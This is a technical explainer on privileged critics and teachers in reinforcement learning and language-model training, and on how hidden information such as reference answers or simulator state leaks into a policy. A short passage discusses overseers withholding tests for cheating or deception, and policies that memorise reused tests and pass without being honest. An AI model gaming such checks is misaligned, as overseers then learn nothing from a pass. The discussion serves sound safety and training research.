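# Privileged teachers and critics in AI training, and how their hidden information can leak

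## Hidden training information and the ways it can leak

In machine learning, privileged information is information that part of the training process can use but the trained system will not have once it is deployed. A robot learning to walk in a simulator has only its joint sensors and a camera, while the program that scores its progress reads the exact position of every object from the simulator's memory. A language model practising mathematics is given only the problem, while the program that marks its work also has the answer. The trained system, which chooses the actions or words, is called the policy, and it is the only part that is deployed.

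The policy may still pick up the hidden information during training. Often this doesn't matter, but it does when people rely on the policy not knowing something, as when a company keeps a test hidden from its model to check whether the model cheats.

### Why trainers get extra information

The term "privileged information" comes from Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, who wanted to give machines the kinds of explanations, comments and comparisons that a human teacher gives a pupil, as well as right answers. Earlier work had used the phrase "learning using hidden information", and they replaced "hidden" with "privileged" because it better expressed the core idea.

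In ordinary supervised learning, a machine trains on pairs (x, y), an example and its label. With privileged information, it trains on triplets (x, x\*, y), where x\* is the extra information, but the rule it learns must work from x alone. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of predicting a patient's condition three weeks after surgery from what doctors know beforehand. The records of past patients also describe complications during the operation and symptoms in the weeks after it. This information isn't available for a new patient before surgery, but it may help the machine learn a better rule. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides on the 2009 paper, describes a task of telling a 5 from an 8 in tiny images. The extra information was an expert's poetic description of each digit, converted into 21 numbers for qualities such as "aggressiveness"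 and "stability".

A teacher's extra information can reduce the number of examples the machine needs. When no rule separates the two classes perfectly, the learning method that Vapnik and Izmailov study has to estimate both the best rule and how badly that rule misses each training example. If a teacher could supply the sizes of those misses, the error would approach the best achievable at a rate of about 1/n in the number of examples n, instead of 1/√n. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference as 320 examples against 100,000, but concede that no real teacher knows the sizes of the misses. A real teacher supplies x\*, from which the machine estimates them, and how much that helps depends on how well the teacher chose x\*.

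Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards for what it does, gives designers a stronger reason to use hidden information. The reward may arrive only once, after a long run of actions, which makes it hard to determine which of them earned it. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) lists additional sensors, the simulator's own state and knowledge of what happened later in the episode as information designers can use. It cites successes with such methods in controlling fusion plasma, racing drones and playing table tennis. The same difficulty arises with language models, where hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one by one) are judged by a single verdict at the end of a response. The dataset already contains the reference answer, because grading requires it, so showing it to one more training component takes almost no extra work.

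### Two exits and a sign

A small example is enough to define the rest of the vocabulary. An agent stands at a fork with two exits. The good exit gives a reward of +1 and the bad one gives −1, and a new coin toss in each episode decides which is which. A sign shows the good exit, but reading it subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. An agent that guesses earns 0 on average. An agent that reads the sign earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is the best any policy can do honestly, meaning from its own observations. A teacher that can see which exit is good walks straight there and earns 1. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) reports experiments on tasks of this kind, including one where the agent has to visit a priest to find out which branch of a fork leads to heaven and which to hell.

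The *state* is the full true situation, including which exit is good. The *history* is everything the policy has observed and done so far in the episode. At first it contains only the sight of the fork, and later it may also include reading the sign and seeing that it showed left. A policy turns a history into probabilities for the next action.

A *critic* is a model that predicts future reward to help determine which actions training should reinforce or discourage. If the critic predicted 0.8 and the episode's reward was −1, the agent did something worse than expected. The critic is used only in training, so designers can let it see the state while the policy sees the history, an arrangement called asymmetric actor-critic.

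A *teacher* is a policy with privileged information, and a *student* is a policy that learns to imitate the teacher without that information. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) combines this setup with distillation, in which one model learns to match another's outputs, in a single framework. The teacher and student can be the same language model. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes a response, and the teacher, a copy of the model with the answer in its prompt, scores each token.

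Two measurements come up repeatedly. *KL divergence* is how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero if they are equal. When the good exit is on the left, the teacher goes left with probability 1, and a student who has not read the sign goes left with probability ½. The divergence of the teacher from the student is therefore 1 × log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. The divergence of the student from the teacher is infinite, because the student sometimes goes right and the teacher never does. *Mutual information* is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another, and it is zero if they are independent. The sign gives one bit about which side is good, and the look of the fork gives none.

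### What counts as leakage

Leakage occurs when a deployed policy depends on privileged information that it was not given and could not infer from its own observations. An agent that reads the sign and turns left depends entirely on the hidden state, but this is not leakage, because the agent inferred that state from the sign. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, gives a larger example from self-driving cars. One agent learns to drive while seeing the exact layout of the scene, and a second learns to imitate it through a camera. This works because the second agent can infer the layout from the camera image.

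A policy can also learn badly because its trainer knew too much, even when none of the trainer's hidden information reaches it. The teacher at the fork already knows the way and never reads the sign, so a student who copies it never learns to read the sign either, and earns 0 where it could have earned 0.8. Robert and Qader describe the same problem in language models. A teacher that has the solution doesn't need words like "wait" and "maybe", so it marks them down. This trains the student not to deliberate, which it will need to do when it doesn't have the solution. In one experiment they review, this kind of training cut the scores of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms.

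The literature does not always keep these apart. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, use "leakage" for models that, when answering new questions, appeal to a "reference solution" they have not been shown. In their example, the model writes that the reference solution gives the answer "No" and starts to doubt its own calculation. This shows that the model has picked up its teacher's habit of consulting a document, but not that an answer has leaked, because the model may well be inventing what the document contains. Yang and colleagues argue that training also teaches the model real answers, a separate claim that needs different evidence.

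### Four routes into the weights

Training changes a policy by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network. Hidden information can influence them by four routes.

Hidden information can reach the policy through the critic's scores. After each episode, training makes an action more or less likely in proportion to R − V(h, z), where R is the reward obtained and V is the critic's prediction from the history h and the privileged information z. So z changes the size of each adjustment, and sometimes its sign. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), which brings privileged critics to language models, shows that the critic's contribution averages out to zero if, given the history, z is independent of the next token the policy chooses. A fixed reference answer meets this condition, but the rest of the policy's own response and the reward it later earns do not.

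**The teacher's actions or token probabilities** can leak much more hidden information, because the student's whole task is to match them. In the set-up that Robert and Qader work through, the teacher gives a probability to each of roughly 150,000 possible tokens at every position of the response. Training then moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's. If the teacher has seen the answer, the answer helps determine whether each of those probabilities rises or falls.

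**The teacher's written data.** In this case, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote with extra information in its prompt, but not on the teacher's probabilities. Removing every mention of that information from the text may not stop it from leaking. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a model prompted to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on such numbers, sometimes took on the obsession. How general this effect is remains in dispute. The paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights.

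Hidden information can leak to the policy through the reward. If a grader holds a hidden test, its score depends on the test, and the policy trains on the score, so each graded attempt can reveal a little about what the grader rewards. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) gives the critic "reward-defining information", such as a reference answer or a grading rubric, and hides it from the policy. Hiding it from the critic too would not close this route, since the reward would still depend on it.

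### Secrets that change and secrets that stay

How much a policy can retain from any of these routes depends on whether the hidden information stays the same across episodes. In the fork example, a new coin toss decides which exit is good in each episode. Before the agent reads the sign, the history looks the same whichever exit is good, so the policy goes left with some fixed probability p. If left is good, it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and if right is good, it earns 1 − 2p. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 0 for every value of p. No critic or teacher could have set p any better, and memorising every past toss would not help, because this episode's coin is tossed after training ends.

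If the good exit is on the left in every training episode, going left at once earns 1, compared with 0.8 for reading the sign first. The policy can store this strategy just by setting p to 1. It can learn to do so from a teacher that always goes left, or from the reward alone after trying each exit. When a fair coin again decides which exit is good, the policy earns 0 on average. If the good exit is always on the right, it earns −1 every time, because training gave it no reason to read the sign.

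Calculating mutual information episode by episode will miss the stored bit, because the good side never varies during training and so has zero mutual information with anything. The bit shows up only if one treats the designer's choice of "left" as something that could have been different.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) includes a task, Poisoned Doors, with one secret that stays fixed and one that changes between episodes. One door opens with a code that is always the same and gives a reward of 1. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the good door is chosen at random each episode. A policy can learn the code by trial and error, but it can't learn which door will be good. A teacher that sees the good door goes straight to it and never enters the code, so a student can't learn the code by imitating it.

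Training data for language models falls between the two, because the answer changes from question to question but stays the same each time a given question comes up. It is as if each fork had a number painted over it, and the number determined which side was good. A policy that sees the numbers can memorize a table of the good sides, with one bit per fork, but the table doesn't help at a fork with a new number. Yang and colleagues argue that self-distillation pushes a student towards such a table, because the student can't take the answer as an input and the only way left to match its teacher more closely is to encode links between questions and answers in its weights.

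Individual training records do leave traces. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models trained on mathematics, medical questions or code, in each case with a teacher that saw the reference answers and a student that did not. Their attack, which tried to distinguish the records used in training from similar unused ones, scored 0.875 on average, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The strongest earlier attack on each model averaged 0.614. This is good evidence that a record can leave a trace even when its answer is kept out of the student's input. The result does not show that anyone can recover the answer, since the attacker starts with both the question and the answer and learns only whether the model trained on them. Part of the trace may also come from practice on the question, because the unused records differ in their questions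 as well as their answers.

### Two meanings of "hidden goal"

A hidden goal can be a target that the student cannot see. Weihs and colleagues use a corridor with the goal at one end or the other and an agent in the middle that sees only a few steps each way. The agent is supposed to find the goal, whose location changes with each episode.

The phrase can also mean an objective or a test that an overseer withholds on purpose. Tests take effort to write, so overseers have good reason to reuse them, and a reused test is a fixed secret that a policy's weights can store. The rubrics of Qi and colleagues are also hidden from the policy, but the critic sees them so that the policy will learn faster. A test for deception is kept secret because a policy that has learned what it checks can pass without being honest, and the overseer then learns nothing from a pass.

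## Critics that see the hidden state

A critic gives the policy one number for each action, and training uses that number to make the action more or less likely. The policy never copies the critic, so hidden information can reach it only through these numbers. For critics that see the true state, researchers have worked out in some detail what information reaches the policy and what can go wrong.

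### One update

Training repeats a short cycle. The policy plays an episode, choosing each action a from its history h and collecting a reward r. For every step, the training program then compares the critic's prediction before the action with what came after it:

δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

Here V(h) is the critic's prediction of future reward after history h, and h′ is the history one step later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A positive error δ means the step went better than predicted. The program adjusts the critic to make δ² smaller, and adds a small multiple of δ × ∇log π(a | h) to the policy's weights. Moving the weights in the direction ∇log π(a | h) makes action a more likely after history h, so the update makes a more likely when δ is positive and less likely when δ is negative.

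The program could instead use R − V(h), where R is the total reward that actually followed. The one-step error replaces most of R with the critic's next prediction, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping makes learning less noisy because chance events in a single episode have less effect, but it also lets the critic's mistakes influence the policy.

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, trained robot policies in a simulator. The policy acted on camera images, while the critic read the state from the simulator. In the one-step error, the change looks like this:

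δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The state s enters the update only through the critic. The factor ∇log π(a | h) depends only on what the policy itself observed and did. So the state can influence how the policy is adjusted, but the policy never receives it as input, and the critic is not used after training. Pinto and colleagues then moved their policies to a real robot without any real-world training, for tasks such as picking up, pushing and moving a block.

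Baisero and Amato analyse the formula above. Pinto and colleagues used a related one, in which the critic scores an action in a state, Q(s, a), and training shifts the policy's action in the direction that raises the score. Many states can produce the same image, so over many samples the policy follows the average of the directions for those states. *Echo* (2026), which uses this kind of critic to train policies from images, derives that average and warns that it may not match the true gradient.

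The idea comes from earlier work on training several agents together, where each agent acts on its own observations while a centralised critic sees all the agents' observations or the full state. Baisero and Amato cite COMA and MADDPG as examples. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained with a critic that also saw the opponent's side of the game.

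Such critics are now routine in robotics. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to recover from falls. Its policy receives joint positions and velocities, rotation speed, the direction of gravity and its own last action. The critic receives all of this plus measures of balance from the simulator. These measures are hard to estimate during a fall because it is unclear which of the robot's contacts with the ground are reliable.

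### What the state leaves out

V(s) should be the average future reward from state s. But future reward depends on what the policy will do, and the policy decides from its history. To compute V(s), one therefore needs the probability of each action in s, which means summing over every history that could have led there:

Pr(a | s) = Σ Pr(h | s) π(a | h)

The problem is that V(s) depends on Pr(h | s), the probability that the agent has history h given that the world is in state s. Histories get longer with every step, so this probability is defined only for a given step, which V(s) doesn't specify. Baisero and Amato conclude that V(s) is generally ill-defined when the policy uses its history. A neural network trained to predict V(s) will still output values, but its target changes with the latest batch of episodes. Adding the step number to the critic's input would make the value well-defined,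 but Baisero and Amato leave open whether it would be unbiased, and they expect such a critic to generalise less well.

Even when V(s) is well-defined, it can be wrong on average. A critic is unbiased if averaging its values over the states that might lie behind a history gives the true value of that history:

V(h) = E[V(s) | h]

Suppose two histories leave the agent with the same belief, meaning the same probability for each possible state, but the policy acts differently after them. The average of V(s) under that belief is the same for both histories, but their true values generally differ because the policy's behaviour does. When the true values differ, the average must be wrong for at least one of the histories.

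The error can be calculated in one of Baisero and Amato's examples. A world is permanently good or permanently bad, with equal probability. The good world always shows the signal "good", and the bad world shows "good" or "bad" at random. At each step the policy repeats the latest signal, and it earns 1 whenever it answers "good". After one "good" signal, the probability that the world is good is ⅔, and the policy is certain to earn 1 on this step. A critic given only the state estimates this reward as 1 in the good world but ½ in the bad world, because it has no access to the signal. Averaged over the two possible worlds, its estimate is therefore too low by ⅓ × ½ = 1/6, whatever the discount factor.

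V(s) is correct in the special case where each observation reveals the whole state and the policy needs only the latest observation. Baisero and Amato point out that the robot tasks of Pinto and colleagues come close to this case, since each image showed the whole workspace with almost nothing blocking the view. Success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that V(s) works when something important is hidden.

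### The sign at the fork

The fork with two exits shows how V(s) can give a misleading training signal. The agent gets +1 for taking the good exit, −1 for taking the bad one, and a penalty of 0.2 for reading the sign. The state is only which exit is good, so reading the sign changes what the agent knows but not the state, and therefore not V(s).

The calculation assumes no discounting (γ = 1) and a critic whose estimate has settled at the average return over all visits to the state. It also assumes that at the start of an episode the policy reads the sign with probability p, and otherwise picks an exit at random. If the policy reads the sign, it always takes the exit shown.

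Every episode contains one visit before any reading, from which the average return is 0.8p, since guessing earns 0. A fraction p of episodes contains another visit, after reading, from which the return is 1. So the total return is 0.8p + p, over 1 + p visits:

V(s) = 1.8p / (1 + p)

At the start of the episode, the critic's average errors are:

- for reading: −0.2 + V(s) − V(s) = −0.2
- for guessing: 0 − V(s) = −1.8p / (1 + p)

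The critic gives the same value before and after the policy reads the sign, so reading gets no credit for the knowledge it brings, and its error is just its penalty, −0.2. The update makes reading more likely only if this error is higher than the average error of guessing, −V(s), which requires 1.8p / (1 + p) > 0.2, or p > 1/8. If the policy reads the sign one time in ten (p = 0.1), V(s) is about 0.16 and guessing has an average error of −0.16. Training then makes reading even rarer, although it is worth 0.8 more than guessing. The credit that reading should have had goes to the next step, walking through the correct exit, where the error is 1 − V(s).

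The threshold of 1/8 depends on how the critic averages. A critic trained by bootstrapping settles where its one-step errors cancel out, at V(s) = 0.8p, which raises the threshold to p > 1/4. V(s) is ill-defined, so it isn't surprising that two ordinary ways of fitting it give different answers. A policy that starts by choosing evenly between reading, left and right has p = 1/3 and would learn to read under either threshold. In a larger world, where reaching the sign takes several correct moves, an untrained policy would read it much less often.

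This failure requires bootstrapping. If the error uses the full return R instead, the average error is 0.8 − V(s) for reading and −V(s) for guessing, so reading is ahead by 0.8 for any value of V(s).

### Putting the history back

Baisero and Amato's remedy is to give the critic both inputs. The history determines how the agent will behave and the state determines how the world will respond, so V(h, s) is always well-defined. It also averages to the correct value:

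V(h) = E[V(h, s) | h]

The policy chooses action a from the history h alone, so knowing a doesn't change the probabilities of the possible states s given h. Averaging Q(h, s, a), the value of taking action a, over those states therefore also gives Q(h, a), the value that the ordinary policy gradient uses, and this makes the policy gradient correct.

At the fork, V(h, s) is 0.8p before reading and 1 after it. The average error is now −0.2 + 1 − 0.8p = 0.8(1 − p) for reading and −0.8p for guessing. The average error for reading is 0.8 higher at every p, which is exactly how much more reading earns.

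This critic sees which exit is good, but its feedback cannot train the policy to pick that exit without reading the sign. If a policy never reads the sign and goes left 90% of the time, the critic predicts +0.8 when left is good and −0.8 when right is good. For going left, the error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when left is good and −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 when right is good. For going right, the errors are −1.8 and +1.8 respectively. The coin makes both cases equally likely, so the errors for each action average to zero. The hidden state therefore affects individual updates but does not push the policy towards either exit on average.

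That result holds for a coin tossed again in each episode, but not for a fixed secret, which the policy can learn from the reward alone. It also assumes exact values. A real critic only approximates them, and with bootstrapping its errors carry over to the policy.

### Eight navigation tasks

Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight tasks in which the agent has to gather information or remember it. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, it has to visit a priest before choosing a branch. In Shopping, it can ask where an item is, and must then walk there and buy it. In Car-Flag, it drives along a track where a flag reveals which end is good. In Cleaner, two robots have to cover a maze, and in Memory-Four-Rooms, a coloured beacon shows which exit to take. The researchers ran every combination of training settings 20 times and compared the methods, each at its best settings.

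| Task | Critic of history, V(h) | Critic of state, V(s) | Critic of both, V(h, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two sizes) | Fails | Fails | Solves it |
| Shopping (two sizes) | Learns | Settles on a worse policy | Learns faster, ends better, or both |
| Car-Flag | Fails | Learns | Matches V(s) |
| Cleaner | Learns | Improves, then collapses | Matches V(h) |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (two sizes) | Learns | Fails | Matches V(h) |

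The researchers also recorded each critic's prediction with the agent at the fork in the larger Heaven-Hell task. V(s) gave the same value whether or not the agent had already visited the priest, because the state contains only the agent's position and the location of heaven. V(h, s) gave a higher value after the visit, so training could reinforce the visit.

The researchers chose these small worlds (the larger Heaven-Hell task has 36 states) because they require information gathering. The flaw in V(s) can matter much less on other tasks. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained a simulated drone to catch another one within ten seconds, using a camera. The critic received both drones' positions and which of four flight patterns the evader was following. In one arena a wall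 could hide the evader, and in theory a critic with access to the past should have had its largest advantage there. Over 20 runs per critic, its advantage over V(s) was marginal. One likely reason is that the reward included a bonus for keeping the evader in view, which encouraged looking without any help from the critic.

The drone experiment also tested a way to include the past with less computation. A critic of history and state normally needs its own recurrent network to summarise the history, in addition to the policy's. Louette and colleagues prove that the critic can use the policy's memory instead. The memory determines the probabilities of the next action, the state and action determine those of the next state, and the next state determines those of the next observation, which updates the memory. State and memory together are therefore enough to predict what follows, even if the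 memory has lost most of the history. This critic matched V(h, s) in final return and learned faster.

*CaPtain* (2026), a method for training language models that control robots by writing code, measured how a critic that sees the physical state assigns credit. A successful grasp raised the critic's prediction by a median of 0.058, while a turn in which the model only looked at the scene changed it by −0.0002. Looking received 1.3% of all credit and blame. That share rose to 35% when the critic could also read the language model's internal activations. *CaPtain* treats the 35% as the error, because the activations reveal how many turns have passed and the critic may be responding to that. The fork example would suggest that 1.3% is too little. Both concerns could be right. Withholding credit for looking may do little harm if a model already looks before it reaches, but a model that still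 has to learn to look would be in the position of the agent with p below 1/8.

### Why the state helps

The policy gradient requires only V(h), so it is not obvious why adding the state should help. Baisero and Amato consider two explanations. They reject the "state as information" explanation, in which the state makes the critic's values more informative by adding something that the history doesn't contain. Their reason is that V(h) already contains exactly the information the gradient needs. They also argue that, in theory, any state drawn at random from the agent's belief would work as well as the true one.

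Baisero and Amato prefer to see the state as a feature. A critic has to learn how to summarise a long history before it can predict anything. The ideal summary would be the belief, and the true state is one random draw from the belief, so the state gives the critic a rough summary from the start of training. They offer this explanation as a conjecture, but it fits the Heaven-Hell results, where V(h) failed even though it is the theoretically correct critic.

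Later work makes a better case for giving the critic extra information than they allowed. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, point out that knowing more about the state can reduce the variance of the returns the critic has to predict. For the policy that goes left 90% of the time, the return is +1 or −1 with equal probability and has a variance of 1. Once the critic knows which exit is good, the variance falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A state drawn at random from the agent's belief would leave the variance at 1, because the draw is unrelated to the reward in that episode. The reduction therefore depends on the critic seeing the true state. However, a less noisy target for the critic does not guarantee smoother policy updates. When this policy goes right, the critic's error is ±1.8, while a critic that saw only the history would have an error of ±1.

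Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, identify another benefit, which arises when the policy's memory is imperfect. They compare a critic that sees only this memory with one that sees the memory and the state. For each they prove an upper bound on the average error after K training updates:

- memory only: error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias
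- memory and state: error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift

ε_td is the ordinary learning error, which shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4). The critic may also be too simple to represent the true values (ε_app), and it may bootstrap from situations that differ from those it trains on (ε_shift). The last term, ε_alias, comes from aliasing, where histories that imply different beliefs about the state can produce the same memory. It grows with the distance between the belief based on the full history and the belief based on the memory. It doesn't depend on K, so more training won't remove it.

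Their example has two labelled doors, one to a treasure and one to a tiger. Both rooms are dark, and the agent remembers only its latest observation. It stays in whichever room it enters, and the treasure room gives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that always enters, the treasure door has a value of 9 and the tiger door has a value of 0. A bootstrapping critic that sees only the agent's memory assigns 4.5 to both doors, because each leads to the observation "dark", which has an average value of 5. A critic that also sees the state can distinguish the two dark rooms and values both doors correctly. The memory-only critic fails here because it lacks the agent's location, whereas the state-only critic failed at the fork because it lacked what the agent had read.

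Lambrechts and colleagues also bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. Giving the critic the state removes aliasing from this bound too, but another term may grow, because the program has to fit a policy update to values that vary with the state using only features of the memory. The analysis covers linear critics and a memory updated by fixed rules, whereas deep learning systems usually learn what to remember. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that learning will be faster on any particular task. Cai and colleagues (2024) bound the number of samples needed by a different algorithm, which estimates beliefs explicitly.

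### Choosing what the critic sees

Designers can give the critic less than the whole state. In a 2026 ICML paper, Ebi and colleagues prove that the policy gradient stays unbiased for any signal i that depends on the current state, as long as the critic also sees the history. The signal can be a single extra sensor reading or the action that an all-seeing expert would take. The expert's action only helps the critic predict reward, and the policy doesn't imitate it. The signal must not reveal the action the policy is about to take, because the proof relies on the policy choosing from the history alone.

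If any such signal is safe, designers need a way to choose a useful one. Ebi and colleagues propose a test that can be run before training. They collect episodes with any policy, even a random one, and fit two models to the history and action, one predicting the return and the other predicting the signal. Then they check whether the two models' errors are related. If they are, the signal contains information about future reward that the history doesn't. To check whether the relation could be chance, they shuffle the return errors between episodes many times and count how often the shuffled data show an equally strong relation.

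For their other test, after collecting the data, they train two critics, one with the signal and one without, and check whether the signal reduces the squared error in predicting returns on held-out episodes.

The researchers trained policies on twelve benchmarks with 20 runs each, using six of Baisero and Amato's tasks and six others, mostly card games that test memory. In Car-Flag, a critic that received only the car's velocity as an extra signal beat one that received the full state. The full-state critic did slightly better on the smaller Heaven-Hell task. It had trouble learning a game of matching face-down cards, probably because most of the state was irrelevant at any moment. For the six added tasks, the researchers show only their best-performing signal, which favours their method. Even so, the ordinary critic with no hidden information did best on one of them.

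Ebi and colleagues checked their tests in an artificial world with five state features. The policy saw the first two, and the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. The policy did best when the critic saw every feature except the irrelevant third, with a total score of about 123,000. It scored about 119,000 when the critic saw the full state and 106,000 when the critic had no hidden information. The standard deviation across the ten runs was around 18,000, so the gap between the best signal and the full state could easily be due to chance. The tests were an imperfect guide to which signals would help. A signal that left out the fifth feature clearly improved the prediction of returns, with an average p-value of 0.009, but the policy trained with it scored 107,000, hardly more than with no hidden information.

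## Critics that see the reference answer in language-model training

For a language model, the history h is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. If a grader gives a finished response 1 for right and 0 for wrong, V(h) is the critic's estimate of the probability that the response will be right. The critic is usually a copy of the language model with an extra output that gives this estimate at every token.

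Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time. In one attempt it sets up the equation well, makes a sign error and then writes a wrong answer. The critic predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the set-up and 0.1 after the error, and the reward is 0. Training can score each step, and every token in it, with the full reward or by bootstrapping:

| Step | Reward minus prediction | Change in prediction |
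|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 |
| Sign error | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 |
| Wrong answer | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |

These scores are called advantages. A setting λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two methods, with λ = 1 giving the first column and λ = 0 the second. The first method penalizes the good set-up for a later mistake, but this evens out over many attempts because the set-up also gets credit when the model succeeds. The second method credits the set-up immediately, but only if the critic's predictions are right.

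Developers often avoid critics because the conventional kind is hard to train reliably (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bringing Value Models Back*). The most common alternative is GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and training subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. Every token in the failed attempt above would then get about −0.5. Developers who do use a critic can make it more accurate by giving it extra information.

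### Information that makes prediction easier

During training, the critic's input can include a reference answer, a worked solution, a grading rubric or other responses to the same prompt.

In the robot tasks, the state gave the critic information that the history often did not contain. A reference answer is different because, as Qi and colleagues point out, the prompt already determines it. An ideal critic could work out the answer, so its prediction would be the same with or without it. A real critic may be no better at mathematics than the policy, but if it is given the answer, it only has to judge whether the response is heading towards it.

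Other responses to the same prompt don't change the ideal prediction either, because the policy writes each one independently. They can still show a real critic what success and failure look like on this problem and how capable the policy currently is. This fits Baisero and Amato's conjecture that hidden information helps mainly by giving the critic a useful feature.

### The admissibility condition

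Under the condition that Venkatraman and colleagues set, the extra information z must be independent of the next token given the history. A short calculation shows why this leaves the average update unchanged. They use λ = 1, so the critic only supplies a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward. For a given h and z, the baseline's average contribution to the update is

V(h, z) × Σ P(y | h, z) ∇log π(y | h),

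where the sum runs over every possible next token y. If z gives no information about the next token beyond what h gives, then P(y | h, z) is just the policy's own probability π(y | h). Each term becomes π(y | h) ∇log π(y | h), which equals ∇π(y | h). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and the contribution vanishes.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The sum is zero for each value of z, so even a reference answer that stays the same throughout training affects the policy's average update only through the reward, not through the baseline.

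The condition fails if the critic sees the reward that the response went on to earn. The best prediction is then the reward, so R − V is zero for every token and the policy learns nothing. Seeing later feedback on the response causes a milder form of this failure. Suppose the policy chooses equally often between a token that always leads to success and one that always leads to failure. An ordinary critic predicts 0.5, which gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. If the critic also sees a test report that is right 90% of the time, it predicts 0.9 after a pass and 0.1 after a fail. Because the report already accounts for most of the difference in reward, the good token's average advantage falls to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.18, and the bad token's becomes −0.18.

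The condition applies to each token separately. If a test report arrives between two attempts in the same episode, the critic can't use it for tokens in the first attempt but can use it for tokens in the second, because the report came before those tokens and so can't depend on them.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved the same condition for reinforcement learning generally. They wanted critics to use hindsight to separate skill from luck. In their example, a girl plays football badly but wins because of a strong teammate she hadn't met before. With hindsight, the critic can use the teammate's strength to attribute the win to luck. This is allowed because her play didn't affect how strong the teammate was. If the hindsight information also reveals her actions, the critic can attribute the effects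 of skill to luck, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness. They trained a network to remove information about the action from the hindsight signal, and performance fell sharply when they weakened that training.

They also correct for signals that fail the condition by multiplying the baseline by π(y | h) / P(y | h, z). This cancels the unwanted weighting, but it can add noise, and it doesn't work if z rules out an action that the policy could have taken, as happens when the critic sees the exact action.

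Information about the reward can also reach the critic through its weights. If the critic trains on a response before scoring it, its prediction may already reflect that response's reward. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore have the critic score each response before they add it to the critic's training data.

GRPO technically breaks the rule because the average it subtracts includes the response's own reward. With K responses per prompt, this only multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K, which is harmless for K = 8. For K = 1, the average is the response's own reward, so every advantage is zero.

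### Gains in training and on new problems

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three tasks. Reasoning Gym is a collection of automatically generated puzzles. In CodeIO, the model predicts a program's output from its input, or finds an input that would produce a given output. In Sudoku, it fills in one cell per turn. The researchers compared the privileged critic with an ordinary critic and, when each prompt had several responses, with the group average.

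| Task | Responses per prompt | What the privileged critic saw | Runs | Result for the privileged critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | The answer | 2 | Similar to the ordinary critic for much of training, then higher |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | The answer | 2 | Smallest gain; both critics beat the group average |
| CodeIO | 4 | The other 3 responses and their rewards | 3 | Beat both; the ordinary critic was slightly below the group average |
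| Sudoku | 4 | The solved grid | 3 | Largest gain |

The gains appear only as curves and bars of training reward, without exact figures. They were larger where the privileged critic improved more on the ordinary critic's reward predictions. Both the gains and the improvement in predictions were smallest in Reasoning Gym with eight responses and largest in Sudoku. An ordinary Sudoku critic has to work out whether a half-filled grid can still be completed, which means solving much of the puzzle.

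The two critics used the same computing resources, so the comparison between them is fair, but the group-average runs used fewer machines (for Sudoku, four instead of six). The bigger weakness is that rewards on training tasks can't show whether the policy got better at new tasks.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (*Privy to the Foil*, 2026) tested their policies on new problems. Their critic usually saw one successful and one failed response to the same prompt, labelled as such, and never the response it was scoring. Averaged over five sets of competition mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this critic reached 50.3% accuracy, compared with 43.5% with an ordinary critic. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 51.6%, compared with 47.9%. When the critic saw only the final answer, the two models scored 45.6% and 48.5%. The larger model's score was only 0.6 points higher than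 with the ordinary critic, a difference that could be due to chance.

The labelled responses also let Liang and colleagues use a much smaller critic. With a 0.6-billion-parameter critic, the smaller policy still scored 47.8%, more than with a full-sized ordinary critic. One would expect this if the extra information mainly makes the critic's task easier.

### An earlier peak

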